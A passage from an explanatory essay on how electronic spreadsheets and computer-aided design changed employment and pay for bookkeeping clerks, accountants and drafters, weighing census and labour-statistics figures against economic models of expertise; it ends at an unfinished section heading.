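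With an electronic spreadsheet, the owner changes the price and the sales growth, and the program recalculates everything else. By trying a few values, the owner finds that sales would have to rise by a little over 14 percent. Before spreadsheets, few shops would have paid a clerk to work that out.

Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, had the idea for an electronic spreadsheet in 1978 while watching a lecturer erase and rewrite figures on a blackboard. He and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc for the Apple II, an early personal computer, and it went on sale in October 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in January 1983. It made better use of IBM's new personal computer than VisiCalc did, and it added charts and a simple database. According to *accounting computerization* (jannesklaas, 2025), a history on a personal blog, Lotus took in $53 million in its first year, compared with the $1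 million forecast in its business plan. Microsoft's Excel was one of several challengers in the late 1980s and later dominated the market.

Accounting offices changed more slowly than these sales suggest. Roman Kepczyk, who joined an Arizona accounting firm in January 1986, recalls that most accountants still wrote on multi-column paper pads, added up figures on desk calculators and sent tax returns to outside data centres. Spreadsheets can therefore explain little of what happened to accounting jobs before the mid-1980s.

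Bookkeepers used machines long before spreadsheets. The National Research Council's *Machines Instead of Clerks* (1987) covers the years from 1910 to 1950, when machines entered bookkeeping and the occupation was becoming women's work. Large firms then put their payrolls on mainframe computers. In an early attempt at General Electric, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen expected the computer to run a payroll for 10,000 employees in two hours, but it had not finished after 40 hours, and the system did not work properly until late 1956. Mainframes eventually took over much of the recording and totalling in big companies, but they did little to help managers work out the effect of changing a price.

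### Testing the 400,000 and the 600,000

The best-known figures on spreadsheets and jobs come from Planet Money, an economics programme on American public radio. In 2015 it reported that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980 and about 600,000 more accountants. The BBC article repeats both numbers. *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, a blog post, quotes an account that applies them to the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, so the comparison ends in about 2014. Goldstein's radio report makes the same argument without the numbers. None of these accounts gives a source for the figures, so the best way to check them is against other counts.

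Census data support the figure of 400,000 clerk jobs lost by 2014. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) counts 1.62 million bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in the 1980 census and 1.11 million in the Census Bureau's annual survey for 2018. That loss of 510,000 is consistent with the earlier figure if the decline continued after 2014, although the two counts may define the occupation differently. Clerks' share of all employment fell proportionally more than their number, from about 1.6 percent to 0.7 percent.

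Counting from 1980 makes the spreadsheet look more important than it was. VisiCalc had then been on sale for a few months, hardly any accounting office used it, and a deep recession soon followed. Some clerks probably lost their jobs to the recession or to mainframes.

The end year matters much more for accountants. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, a business school research brief, cites a Bloomberg analysis of official data that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier, leaving 1.6 million. If the counts are comparable, ending the comparison in 2024 would remove more than half of the 600,000 extra accountants, which is all the growth since 2014 and perhaps some from before then.

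Some of the change may also have come from employers retitling clerks as accountants. Counting the two occupations together avoids this problem, and by Planet Money's figures they gained a net 200,000 jobs. There were 1.62 million clerks alone in 1980, so the combined increase was well under 12 percent, while total American employment grew by nearly half. Accounting as a whole therefore employed a shrinking share of the workforce even as the number of accountants rose.

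Two other Bureau of Labor Statistics series cover shorter periods. *Employed full time*, which leaves out part-time and self-employed bookkeepers, shows 1.11 million clerks in 2000 and 1.00 million in 2004. *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* includes everyone who works in firms that sell accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services, whatever their job. Employment in those firms rose 11 percent between 2021 and 2025.

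| Group | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks, Planet Money | 1980 to about 2014 | −400,000 |
| Clerks, Autor and Thompson | 1980 to 2018 | −510,000 (−32%) |
| Full-time clerks, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2000 to 2004 | −108,000 (−10%) |
| Accountants, Planet Money | 1980 to about 2014 | +600,000 |
| Accountants, UCLA Anderson Review | five years to about 2024 | −340,000 (−18%) |
| All staff of accounting firms, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2021 to 2025 | +11% |

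The last two rows can both be true because they cover different people. Many accountants work in the finance departments of other businesses, and accounting firms also employ clerks, payroll staff and consultants. Either most of the losses were outside accounting firms, or the firms have been hiring people with other titles. In both cases, customers are still buying accounting services, but fewer of the people who provide them are accountants.

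### What people expected in the 1980s

While spreadsheets were spreading, people worried about job losses across all office work. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reviewed three decades of data for a National Academy of Sciences panel on women's employment. Clerical workers, such as secretaries, bank tellers and bookkeepers, grew from just under one in ten American workers in 1940 to one in five in 1980. Some people in the 1960s had wrongly predicted that computers would eliminate many of these jobs.

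Clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, for the first time in 25 years apart from an oddity in the 1971 data. Personal computers had arrived in offices during the deepest recession since the 1930s, so it was hard to tell which caused the fall. The recession alone did not seem enough to explain it, because clerical employment had kept growing through the 1975 recession while total employment fell. Hunt and Hunt asked whether clerical workers would lose their jobs as farm workers had, by becoming so productive that fewer of them were needed.

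They compared existing forecasts, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 1982 to 1995, rather than making their own, and examined how each forecaster's assumptions about technology had shaped the result. This was sensible because nobody measured how much work clerks produced, only how many clerks there were.

By Autor and Thompson's somewhat narrower definition, clerical and administrative jobs fell from 16.2 percent of American employment in 1980 to about 12.5 percent in 2018. Total employment grew by more than half, so the number of clerical workers still rose by roughly a fifth. Bookkeeping clerks did much worse than clerical workers in general, probably because so much of their work was arithmetic and copying.

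### Why the remaining clerks earned more

*Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson, reports that employment of accounting clerks fell 32 percent, while the remaining clerks' hourly pay rose 39 percent after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks, who count and record stock, also lost routine tasks to computers, but their hourly pay fell 13 percent, from $14.30 to $12.43, and their employment rose 175 percent, from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

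Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the computer removed. Their model ranks tasks by difficulty from 0 to 1, and a person who can do one task can also do every easier one. Each occupation is ranked by its hardest task. Every occupation also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines can't. They assume that one person must do all the tasks that remain after automation, because splitting them among several people would be inefficient. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task can therefore hold the job.

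Automation starts with the easiest tasks that require training and moves on to harder ones. Suppose one occupation is at 0.4 on the scale and another is at 0.8, and machines can now do everything up to 0.5. With the values in Autor and Thompson's illustration, machines do 45 percent of the tasks in the harder occupation. Its workers still need the same expertise, so no new people can enter. Each worker produces more, and pay rises. In the easier occupation, machines do a smaller share of the tasks, 31 percent, but these include every task that needed training. Anyone can now do the job, so newcomers arrive and pay drops to the level of unskilled work.

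In the model, employment in the easier occupation jumps as soon as the barrier disappears. Employment in the harder occupation stays the same, so it shrinks only relative to the easier one. If automation increases further, employment in the easier occupation gradually declines.

On this view, accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complicated reconciliations, which involve finding out why two records disagree. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing stock, leaving inventory clerks with counting and shelving, which many more people could do.

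The explanation depends on the model's assumption that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above 1. This rules out the possibility that businesses needed only so much bookkeeping and stopped buying more as it got cheaper. Autor and Thompson concede that this could plausibly explain the clerks' decline instead.

Their own data suggest that software also reduced the hours of accounting clerks' work that businesses wanted. Average pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter between 1980 and 2018, so clerks' pay rose by only about a tenth relative to other workers' pay, while their share of employment fell by more than half. The higher bar to entry could be the whole explanation only if employers cut clerks' share that much because clerks had become a tenth more expensive, which seems unlikely. Inventory clerks fit the model better. Their pay fell by about 30 percent relative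 to other workers' pay and their share of employment rose by about three-quarters, though the growth of online shopping and its warehouses must have contributed to that rise.

### Measuring expertise in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then tested whether the pattern holds beyond two kinds of clerk. They compared official task descriptions for 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018, and needed a way to score how much expertise each task requires.

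Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in task descriptions. People who often discuss a specialised subject develop short names for its concepts, so a word that is rare and confined to one field usually signals expert work. "Elasticity" is such a word, while "pernicious" is rare but appears in writing on every subject. The word scores come from a guide to word frequencies in American school and college texts, in which "luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". Some everyday words, such as "mop", are also rare in print, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

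The method handles vague task descriptions poorly. Executives, for example, score low because their listed tasks contain phrases like "improve efficiency". This probably matters less when measuring changes over time, since a description that was vague in 1977 was likely still vague in 2018.

Autor and Thompson identified removed and added tasks using a language model that turns each task description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had none in 1977. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

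Where the remaining and added tasks demanded more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. A rise in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ) was associated with about 1.8 percent higher pay and 5 percent fewer workers. Separately, a 10 percent increase in an occupation's number of tasks was associated with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more workers.

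These effects are statistically clear, but the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth. *Expertise* finds that occupations requiring one standard deviation more expertise pay 16 to 31 percent more before adjusting for education and type of occupation. After adjusting, the premium is about 7 percent in 1980 and 12 percent in 2018. The essay overstates this result by presenting the 16 to 31 percent range as the adjusted premium.

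Changes in tasks could cause changes in pay, or the reverse, so Autor and Thompson also used the 1977 descriptions alone to predict how each occupation's expertise would change. They had another language model label the tasks that follow explicit rules, which computers were about to take over, and calculated the effect of removing all of them. The labels matched their own judgement in 89 of the 100 cases they checked. Relative pay later fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it, which is good evidence for the pay half of the theory.

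The evidence for the employment prediction is weaker. Across all 300 occupations in this test, the predicted gain in expertise had no detectable effect on employment. The expected effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of factory machine operators. They argue that these four violate the model's assumption that every job keeps some tasks a machine cannot do. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but it means the theory is of little use for occupations that automation nearly eliminates.

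### Accounting graduates

On the optimistic reading, accountants should have gained even more than the clerks who kept their jobs. Spreadsheets did the accountants' arithmetic, left the judgement to them and gave their clients a reason to ask for more analysis. In Goldstein's words, accountants "were thinking creatively about business".

*Technological Investment and Accounting* (Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, 2024) found a less favorable result for accountants between 2009 and 2019. It combined census records of about 660,000 Americans who had business degrees with figures on how much each industry spent on software. Software spending grew by 11 percent in a typical year. Growth of that size in an industry went with 0.8 percent more jobs for people who had studied accounting, compared with 1.7 percent for those with other business degrees and 2.4 percent for those who had studied finance.

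Pay followed the same order. Finance graduates' pay rose with software spending, while accounting graduates' pay fell slightly behind that of other business graduates. If a shortage of accountants had held back employment, their pay should have risen. Friedman and colleagues conclude that employers wanted less accounting labour because software could do some of the work.

The result held among people in the same state and year, a comparison that allows for differences in licensing rules. It also held after allowing for spending on equipment, which matters because a booming industry might both buy software and favour finance graduates. Comparing accounting and finance graduates within the same industry and year did not change it either.

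The study cannot isolate the effect of spreadsheets, which were already thirty years old in 2009, because its measure of software also includes products such as tax packages and programs that firms write for themselves. It also follows people by what they studied, and many accounting graduates work in other jobs. Jobs for accounting graduates did grow where software spending grew, but more slowly, so the study found that software helped accountants less than it helped the comparison group.

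Finance graduates use spreadsheets at least as heavily as accountants do. According to the BBC article, many jobs in high finance consist of changing assumptions and watching the columns recalculate, and these jobs barely existed before 1979. So much of the new demand for analysis may have gone to people outside accounting, just as desktop publishing brought work to designers rather than typesetters.

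The expertise model may explain why pay rose for clerks but was sluggish for accounting graduates. Software that only adds up columns removes an accountant's easy tasks. Tax software also contains the rules that a preparer once had to know, and knowing them may be the hardest part of a junior accountant's job. Friedman and colleagues found that the 2 percent of accounting graduates with a minor in a technical subject earned about 1.5 percent more for each typical year's growth in spending on prepackaged software. The oldest quarter of accounting graduates lost pay as software spending rose.

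### The shortage of accountants

Students seem to have responded to the widening pay gap between accounting and finance. The median accounting graduate earned about $5,000 a year less than the median finance graduate in 2009 and $17,000 less in 2021. Accounting's share of American business graduates fell from 22 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021, while finance's share rose from 10 to 16 percent. Friedman and colleagues show that in states where the gap widened, fewer students went on to choose accounting.

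By the early 2020s companies were complaining, some of them in their financial statements, that they could not find enough accountants. The number of people taking the exam to become a certified public accountant was the lowest since 2006, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It attributes this to employers who would rather spend money on software than raise starting salaries, which leads students to study something else. The remaining accountants then work longer hours, and more of them leave.

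If so, software caused part of the loss of 340,000 accountants by changing what students chose to study, not through dismissals. This is plausible, but the evidence mostly comes from before the fall. The study's employment and pay data end in 2019, and the accountants who left during the pandemic had chosen their degrees years earlier. Friedman and colleagues do not claim that software is the only cause, and allow that the cost of qualifying and the working hours may also have contributed.

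If software does explain much of the shortage, the effects will reach senior positions later, because senior accountants start as junior ones. An employer that uses software for entry-level work trains fewer people to do the work that software cannot.

### Managers who made their own spreadsheets

Spreadsheets also let people who were neither clerks nor accountants do their own calculations. According to elmerdata.ai, a personal blog, specialists had controlled earlier business computers, but with a spreadsheet a dean or a financial analyst could change an assumption and see the projected result at once. Goldstein reports that doctors use spreadsheets to calculate anaesthesia and that a casino uses one to place its slot machines. Kestenbaum and Goldstein (2017), in a podcast episode, describe how spreadsheets spread from finance to health and entertainment.

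Most of these calculations took no work from an accountant, because nobody would have done them without a spreadsheet. Similarly, many of the programs that General Motors engineers wrote in FORTRAN answered questions that would otherwise have been left alone. Bricklin's mother, a school principal, kept track of her students in VisiCalc for a couple of years before she realised that it could calculate.

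Accounting packages for small businesses threatened jobs more directly, because the owner would otherwise have paid a bookkeeper. Scott Cook, whose company sold Quicken for managing household bills, noticed in the 1980s that small firms were using it in their offices. He concluded that their owners hated accounting. In 1991 he released QuickBooks, which he promoted as "the first accounting software with no accounting in it". According to jannesklaas, it outsold its rivals within two months.

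Accounting software also created some work, though not always for long. Caroline Olsen built a small business installing an earlier package, Peachtree, and teaching clients' employees to use it. Most of her clients later moved to QuickBooks, which was cheaper and easy enough to use without her.

People who build their own spreadsheets also have to find their own mistakes. A spreadsheet error contributed to a trading loss of about $6 billion at JP Morgan. The spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look half as large as it was.

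Nobody has counted how many hours managers and analysts spend on work that clerks and accountants used to do, but the changing mix of jobs gives an indirect hint. In Autor and Thompson's data, managers and executives rose from 12.6 percent of American employment in 1980 to about 16.6 percent in 2018, while the clerical share fell by nearly the same amount. Many other things changed in those years, but this is what one would expect if managers had taken over some of the work that office staff once did for them.

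## Did computer-aided design reduce the number of drafters?

CAD let engineers and architects take over drawing from drafters, much as spreadsheets let managers do sums that clerks had once done for them. The United States had about 320,000 drafters in 1980 and 180,200 in 2025, while total employment grew by about 70 percent. CAD very probably explains part of the fall, but the number of drafters stayed above 300,000 until the mid-1990s, even though firms could buy complete CAD systems from 1970.

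Early CAD workstations were too expensive and too hard to learn for anyone but regular operators, who were often drafters. Drafters lost work once the machines were cheap enough to put on every engineer's desk and the software could produce drawings from a model the engineer needed anyway.

### Moving a door on paper

Before CAD, an engineer or architect worked out a design and handed over sketches, calculations and notes. A senior drafter turned these into a layout, a scale drawing of the whole object. Detailers then drew each part separately, with the dimensions and materials that a workshop or builder would need. A checker looked for mistakes in the drawings, and a tracer, usually the most junior person, copied them onto translucent cloth or film for making prints. In a small office, one person might do several of these jobs.

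Suppose an architect moves a door by half a metre after the drawings are finished. The door appears on the floor plan, on the elevation (the wall seen from the front), on the structural drawing showing the beam above it, and on the electrical plan, because the light switch is beside it. A drafter has to scrape the old lines off four sheets, redraw the door and the wall around it, and correct every dimension measured to the door. Someone then checks the four sheets against each other, and the office sends new prints to everyone who has the old ones. If the drafter forgets the electrical plan, the switch may end up behind the door.

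### Electronic drawing boards

In 1963 Ivan Sutherland, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, demonstrated Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on a computer screen with a light pen. The first complete commercial systems for computer-aided design (CAD) followed in 1970, according to *Improving the Productivity of Engineering and Manufacturing Using CAD/CAM* (1981), a survey of about 200 CAD users by the consultancy INPUT. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, describes the simpler kind of CAD as an "electronic drawing board".

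That kind of CAD automated the handwork. A drafter could draw a window once and copy it forty times, move a line without scraping off ink, and print a clean sheet without a tracer. But the drafter still had to move the door on all four drawings, because the computer stored each sheet as a separate, unlinked set of lines. Tracing disappeared and detailing became faster, but checkers had as much to check as before.

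Most of the work also stayed with specialists. They operated the workstations in 60 percent of the organisations that INPUT surveyed, and in 80 percent of those in architecture. A new user needed three to four weeks to learn the basics and about 20 weeks to become fully proficient, which would hardly be worthwhile for an engineer who drew only now and then. Most systems reached their limit at six to eight workstations. Four-fifths of the workstations were in a central room, partly because they had to be close to the main processor. An engineer who wanted a change therefore usually still handed it to a specialist.

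Cheaper machines removed this barrier. In 1982 a new company, Autodesk, released AutoCAD, a drawing program for personal computers. In 1984 the employment chapter of the congressional report, *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, noted that as terminals spread and became easier to use, firms would have less reason to delegate drafting to specialists.

### Drawings that come from a model

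In the late 1980s, programs such as Pro/ENGINEER made a three-dimensional model the master record and generated the drawings from it. Suppose an engineer wants to widen a steel plate from 100 to 120 millimetres and keep its hole in the middle. With separate drawings, a drafter changes the width in the front and top views and moves the hole from 50 to 60 millimetres from the edge in both. In the model, the engineer has already specified that the hole lies in the middle, so when the engineer types 120, the program moves the hole and redraws every view.

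The core of a detailer's job had been working out the views and carrying dimensions from one to the next. Software took over most of this work, and engineers took over the rest by building the model. Many engineers needed a model anyway, to calculate whether a part was strong enough.

CAD made some drawings unnecessary. INPUT describes programs that produced machine-tool instructions directly from a part's shape in the CAD file. CAD could also move work from production into the design office. According to *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, one aircraft manufacturer used to build full-scale mock-ups of its pipework and match the production pipes against them. After it wrote a CAD program for designing the pipes, engineers and technicians did on computers what skilled production workers had done with real pipes.

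Building information modelling (BIM) extends the idea to whole buildings. Revit, one of the best-known BIM programs, came out in 2000. The door is now an object in a shared model, with a position, a size and a type. When the architect moves it, the plan, the elevation and the list of doors all change, and the structural and electrical engineers can see the new position in the same model. The engineers still have to decide whether the beam is long enough and where the switch should go, but nobody has to compare four sheets to see whether they agree, which had been much of the checker's work.

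Drafters use these systems too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current handbook page, *Drafters*, lists them with architects, engineers and construction managers as people who work together on a BIM model. The bureau expects CAD and BIM to reduce employment in many kinds of drafting, because each drafter produces more and because engineers and architects can do many of the tasks that drafters used to do.

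### How much faster drafting became

INPUT interviewed managers and senior technical staff who worked directly with CAD systems, most of them in the United States. They estimated that CAD raised drafting productivity by 0 to 900 percent, with typical answers between 100 and 300 percent. A typical drafter thus produced two to four times as much per hour, so *k* in the employment formula, the fraction of the old hours still needed, fell to between 0.5 and 0.25.

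These estimates come from users, but sellers helped to sponsor the study and supplied some of the names. The managers may also have wanted to justify an expensive purchase, and few had measured much. Hardly any firm had formal standards for how long an engineering task should take. Drafting was the best-measured activity because drawings are easy to count. For CAD as a whole, the answers ranged from below zero to more than 4,000 percent, probably as much because of poor measurement as because of real differences between firms.

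CAD cut the hours needed for a drawing by more than it cut the cost. In 1981 an hour at a CAD workstation cost $40 on average, including the operator's pay, overheads and the equipment. If an hour of drafting at an ordinary board cost half as much, doubling the output per hour would have left the cost of a drawing unchanged, and halving it would have taken a fourfold gain. With a doubling, a firm would have needed half as many drafters for the same drawings and had no saving to pass on to customers. With a fourfold gain, it would have needed a quarter as many, and keeping them all would have required selling four times as many drawings at half the price, a price elasticity of demand of 2. Such a response is unlikely, because drafting is too small a part of a building's cost for cheaper drawings to sell many more buildings.

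The better hope for drafters was that each product would use more drawings. Designers could revise more often when a revision took an hour instead of a day. A newspaper reported in 1983 that the food-container maker Tupperware employed more people in drafting after it adopted CAD because the department could produce more. But a company can add drafters by winning business from competitors that then cut theirs, so the Tupperware case is weak evidence about drafters in general.

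Firms most commonly bought CAD to cut costs. Around two-thirds or more of the mechanical and architectural users INPUT interviewed rated cost savings 9 or 10 out of 10 as a reason. The savings often came from not having to hire staff the firm would otherwise have needed. That would have reduced the number of drafting jobs without dismissals, much as it did for keypunch operators and programmers.

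Electronics companies rated cost lower because some could no longer develop their products without CAD. Integrated circuits had become too complex to design by hand in a reasonable time, so in this industry CAD created design work more than it replaced drafting. Most of that work seems to have gone to engineers. In 2025 only 18,900 people worked as electrical and electronics drafters.

### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

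In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, Congress's advisers expected CAD to reduce the demand for drafters unless firms began to design many more products, because each design would take fewer drafting hours and engineers might complete designs without drafters. They also expected demand for drafters to last "for quite some time", partly because firms were retraining the drafters they had. Both expectations proved about right, as the number of drafters had barely changed twelve years later and then fell.

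They were less sure who would employ the remaining drafters. Car and aircraft makers were starting to send designs to their suppliers by computer, which could leave the suppliers with less to draw. Firms might send drafting out to specialist companies, whose efficiency would further reduce the number of drafters. Or they might bring it back in-house once the CAD files could drive their machine tools. One research centre had already created a job called "CAD/CAM operator" and hired technicians for it instead of paying outside firms.

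The chapter also distinguishes depth of skill, the training and judgement that a single task needs, from breadth, the range of tasks a person can do. The advisers found that computerised equipment tended to reduce depth, because people could learn many of its tasks quickly and had fewer decisions to make. At least one CAD system on the market prevented detailers from permanently changing a design. The effect on breadth depended on how employers divided the work, so people using the same software could become operators who did a few tasks or designers who did many.

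The economists Leontief and Duchin estimated how the spread of computers would affect employment across the whole economy. They used an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from every other industry and how many workers of each kind it needs per unit of output. They changed the figures to reflect the use of computers and calculated the effect on employment. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, partly because building the new equipment would employ people.

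That conclusion depended on workers being able to move to the occupations and industries that needed them, so it offered little reassurance to drafters who wanted to stay in drafting. The model also counted the jobs that came from making computers, but it left out part of the scale effect because it took consumer demand as given.

According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1982 projections of employment by occupation in 1995 assumed that firms would use more CAD. The timing of CAD's effect on employment was harder to predict than its direction, because a tool that doubles output per hour reduces employment in an occupation only as fast as firms adopt it.

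### From 320,000 drafters to 180,200

The figures below come from successive editions of the Bureau's handbook, with the earlier ones rounded. The shares are approximate.

| Year | Drafters | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 300,000 | 0.38% |
| 1980 | about 320,000 | 0.32% |
| 1996 | about 310,000 | 0.23% |
| 2006 | about 250,000 | 0.17% |
| 2023 | 204,500 | 0.12% |
| 2025 | 180,200 | 0.11% |

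Drafters' share of employment was already falling in the 1970s, when few firms had CAD, so something else must have caused the early decline. Between 1980 and 1996 the share fell by more than a quarter, but the number of drafters hardly changed, so someone looking only at the head count in 1996 could have concluded that CAD had not harmed drafters. Over the next three decades the number of drafters fell by about two-fifths.

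The figures around 2000 are unreliable. The handbook gave about 280,000 drafters for 1998, 210,000 for 2000 and 250,000 for 2004. An occupation is unlikely to lose a quarter of its jobs in two boom years and regain more than half of them in the slump that followed. The Bureau was changing its survey and the way it classified occupations at the time, as it was for programmers, and that probably accounts for most of the dip. Comparing 1996 with 2006 is more reliable than comparing either year with 2000.

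The latest fall, of 12 percent in two years, is also surprisingly fast, and revisions to the survey may have exaggerated it. The edition with the 2023 figure projected a slight decline over the following decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects growth of 1 percent by 2035, from the lower starting point, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. The expected change differs by speciality:

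| Type of drafter | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 104,100 | +5% |
| Mechanical | 42,100 | −6% |
| Electrical and electronics | 18,900 | −3% |
| Other | 15,200 | −7% |

The Bureau attributes the difference to architects and civil engineers relying more on drafters in the early stages of design. Mechanical drafters' work is being automated, as in the steel plate example, because the engineer builds the model and the program produces the drawings. Construction slumps and the decline of American manufacturing also reduced the need for drawings, so CAD cannot account for the whole fall in drafter employment since 1996.

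### Engineers and architects who draw for themselves

An engineer who gives a change to a drafter has to explain it, wait for the drawing, check it and perhaps send it back. With a model on the screen, making a small change may take less time than describing it. For a large set of routine drawings, the drafter's lower pay matters more. American mechanical engineers earned a median of $104,110 in 2025 and drafters $68,090. Leaving aside the explaining and checking, an engineer who does the drawing saves money only by finishing it in less than about two-thirds of the time a drafter would take.

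This comparison helps explain why there are fewer drafters but the job still exists. It also suggests that the first work to move was the many small corrections that used to pass between the design office and the drawing office. As with airline check-in, the statistics leave out the hours that users now spend on this work.

The number of American engineers grew more slowly than total employment, which suggests that employers did not need extra engineers to absorb the drafting. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* puts the number of engineers in 1980 at over 1.1 million, or between three and four for every drafter. By the early 2020s there were roughly 1.7 million, or about eight for every drafter. That is an increase of about half, while total employment grew by more than 60 percent. Between 1996 and the early 2020s, the number of architects rose by about 30 percent, from about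 94,000 to a little over 120,000, slightly faster than total employment, which rose by about a quarter.

A rough calculation shows how engineers could take on drafting without extra staff. If drafters had kept their 1980 share of employment, the United States would have had about 540,000 of them in 2025, 360,000 more than it did. With CAD at the productivity that users reported in 1981, the work of those 360,000 would take a quarter to a half of the old hours, or 90,000 to 180,000 full-time jobs. Spread over 1.7 million engineers, that is two to four hours a week each. The true figure is probably lower, because later software was much better and some drawings are no longer needed.

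The number of engineers grew alongside CAD, but seems to have grown mostly for other reasons, which were already at work in the 1970s and early 1980s. The congressional report names defence spending as the main influence on the employment of aeronautical engineers, and attributes the relatively large growth in electrical engineering to the spread of microelectronics.

The strongest evidence that CAD itself raised demand for engineers comes from electronics, where firms used it to design products they could not have designed without it. The advisers also thought cheaper design was leading other firms to do more of it and hire more engineers, but they expected this effect to fade as each engineer's output rose. The car maker Chrysler, for example, did not plan to employ more engineers and designers as it expanded CAD, and intended to use the time saved for work such as tooling and product testing.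 A large aerospace company predicted that it might need up to a third fewer engineers and related technical staff once its automation plans were complete, and up to 80 percent fewer for some production engineering tasks.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* contains the best description of how CAD changed engineers' own jobs, in its account of an unnamed maker of commercial aircraft. The company's aircraft division employed 40,000 people. Its managers wanted a single stream of shared data from first design to finished aeroplane, so that nobody had to copy figures between departments' documents. The company reported less routine work, fewer errors, access to the latest version of every design, and the freedom to revise designs more often and try alternatives.

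The benefits to engineers were uneven. Engineers at the start of the process would have broader and more technical jobs, because the system carried their decisions forward automatically, leaving fewer decisions for engineers further along. One company official expected the people who remained to be part of a tightly controlled process that had lost "the ingenuity of the craft". Two researchers gathered this evidence from a small, non-random sample of interviews during a visit of at most eight days, and much of it concerns what the company planned. Still, it suggests that some engineers gained, while others lost out along with drafters.

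### Drafters' pay and training

In 2025 the median drafter earned 34 percent more than the median American worker, who earned $50,980. The lowest-paid tenth of drafters earned less than $46,700 and the highest-paid tenth more than $102,590. Electrical and electronics drafters had the highest median, at $76,870. The median for architectural and civil drafters was $66,150, although they are the only group the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow.

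Employers still want about as much training as they did before CAD was common, although CAD shortened the time needed to learn many individual tasks. According to the 1984 congressional report, conventional drafting took at least two years of technical training, compared with at least four years for electrical engineering. The usual qualification today is an associate's degree, which takes about two years full-time at a community college or technical school.

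The two years of training now cover design fundamentals and CAD software, and employers expect drafters to calculate angles, weights and costs and to add details from their own knowledge of building techniques. Much of this goes beyond the tracer's or junior detailer's work and overlaps with the designer's. In Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, drafters resemble accounting clerks more than inventory clerks, because their numbers have fallen and the job still requires training. The model would also predict that drafters' wages have risen relative to other people's since CAD arrived, but the 2025 pay figures cannot show whether they have.

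The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 14,400 openings a year for drafters until 2035, equal to 8 percent of the current workforce. As with programmers, nearly all of these openings will come from turnover, because the occupation will add only about 110 jobs a year.

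## How much of the change did the tools cause?

The number of programmers rose after the compiler arrived, the number of accountants rose after the spreadsheet, and the number of drafters fell after CAD. The timing does not show that the tools caused these changes, because over the same decades computers became far cheaper, accounting rules changed, factories closed and firms sent office work abroad. Rough arithmetic can put limits on how much some of these other causes contributed, and studies that compare hundreds of occupations provide a separate check.

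### Programmers and cheap computers

Compilers and cheaper hardware both cut the cost of a program, and Backus's and Ryckman's figures allow a rough comparison of their effects. The comparison uses a mid-1950s computer centre that spent half its budget on programmers and half on the machine, and used half the machine's time for debugging. It covers three cases: a compiler removes four-fifths of the programming and debugging, the price of computing falls by nine-tenths (an illustrative figure), or both happen. It assumes a price elasticity of 1.8, about the level at which FORTRAN alone would have kept General Motors' coders in work.

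| What changes | Cost of a program | Programs bought | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compiler only | 0.40 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Cheap hardware only | 0.55 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Both | 0.13 | 39 | 7.9 |

In this example, the compiler adds no jobs while the machine is expensive, because the cost of running programs keeps their price up. Once hardware is cheap, the same compiler multiplies the number of programmers by 2.7. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the growth came from the compiler and what percentage from cheaper hardware. Together they produce an eightfold rise, well short of the actual twentyfold to fiftyfold rise between 1958 and 1970. Much of the rest probably came from firms finding new uses for computers, which would not have existed in 1958 even at lower prices.

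Offshoring is the main rival explanation for the later fall in jobs under the narrow title of programmer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a further decline from 2019 to 2029 and attributes most of it to work moving abroad. Between 2008 and 2018 the occupation lost 176,400 American jobs. Even if all of them had gone overseas, the loss would be less than half of the 429,400 jobs that developers of application software gained in the same decade. Offshoring may explain why there were fewer jobs under the programmer title, but it was too small to stop programming work as a whole from growing.

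Offshoring is also partly an effect of the tools. A contractor in another country can work on a COBOL program or a CAD file without visiting the customer's machine room or drawing office.

### Accountants and the growth of the economy

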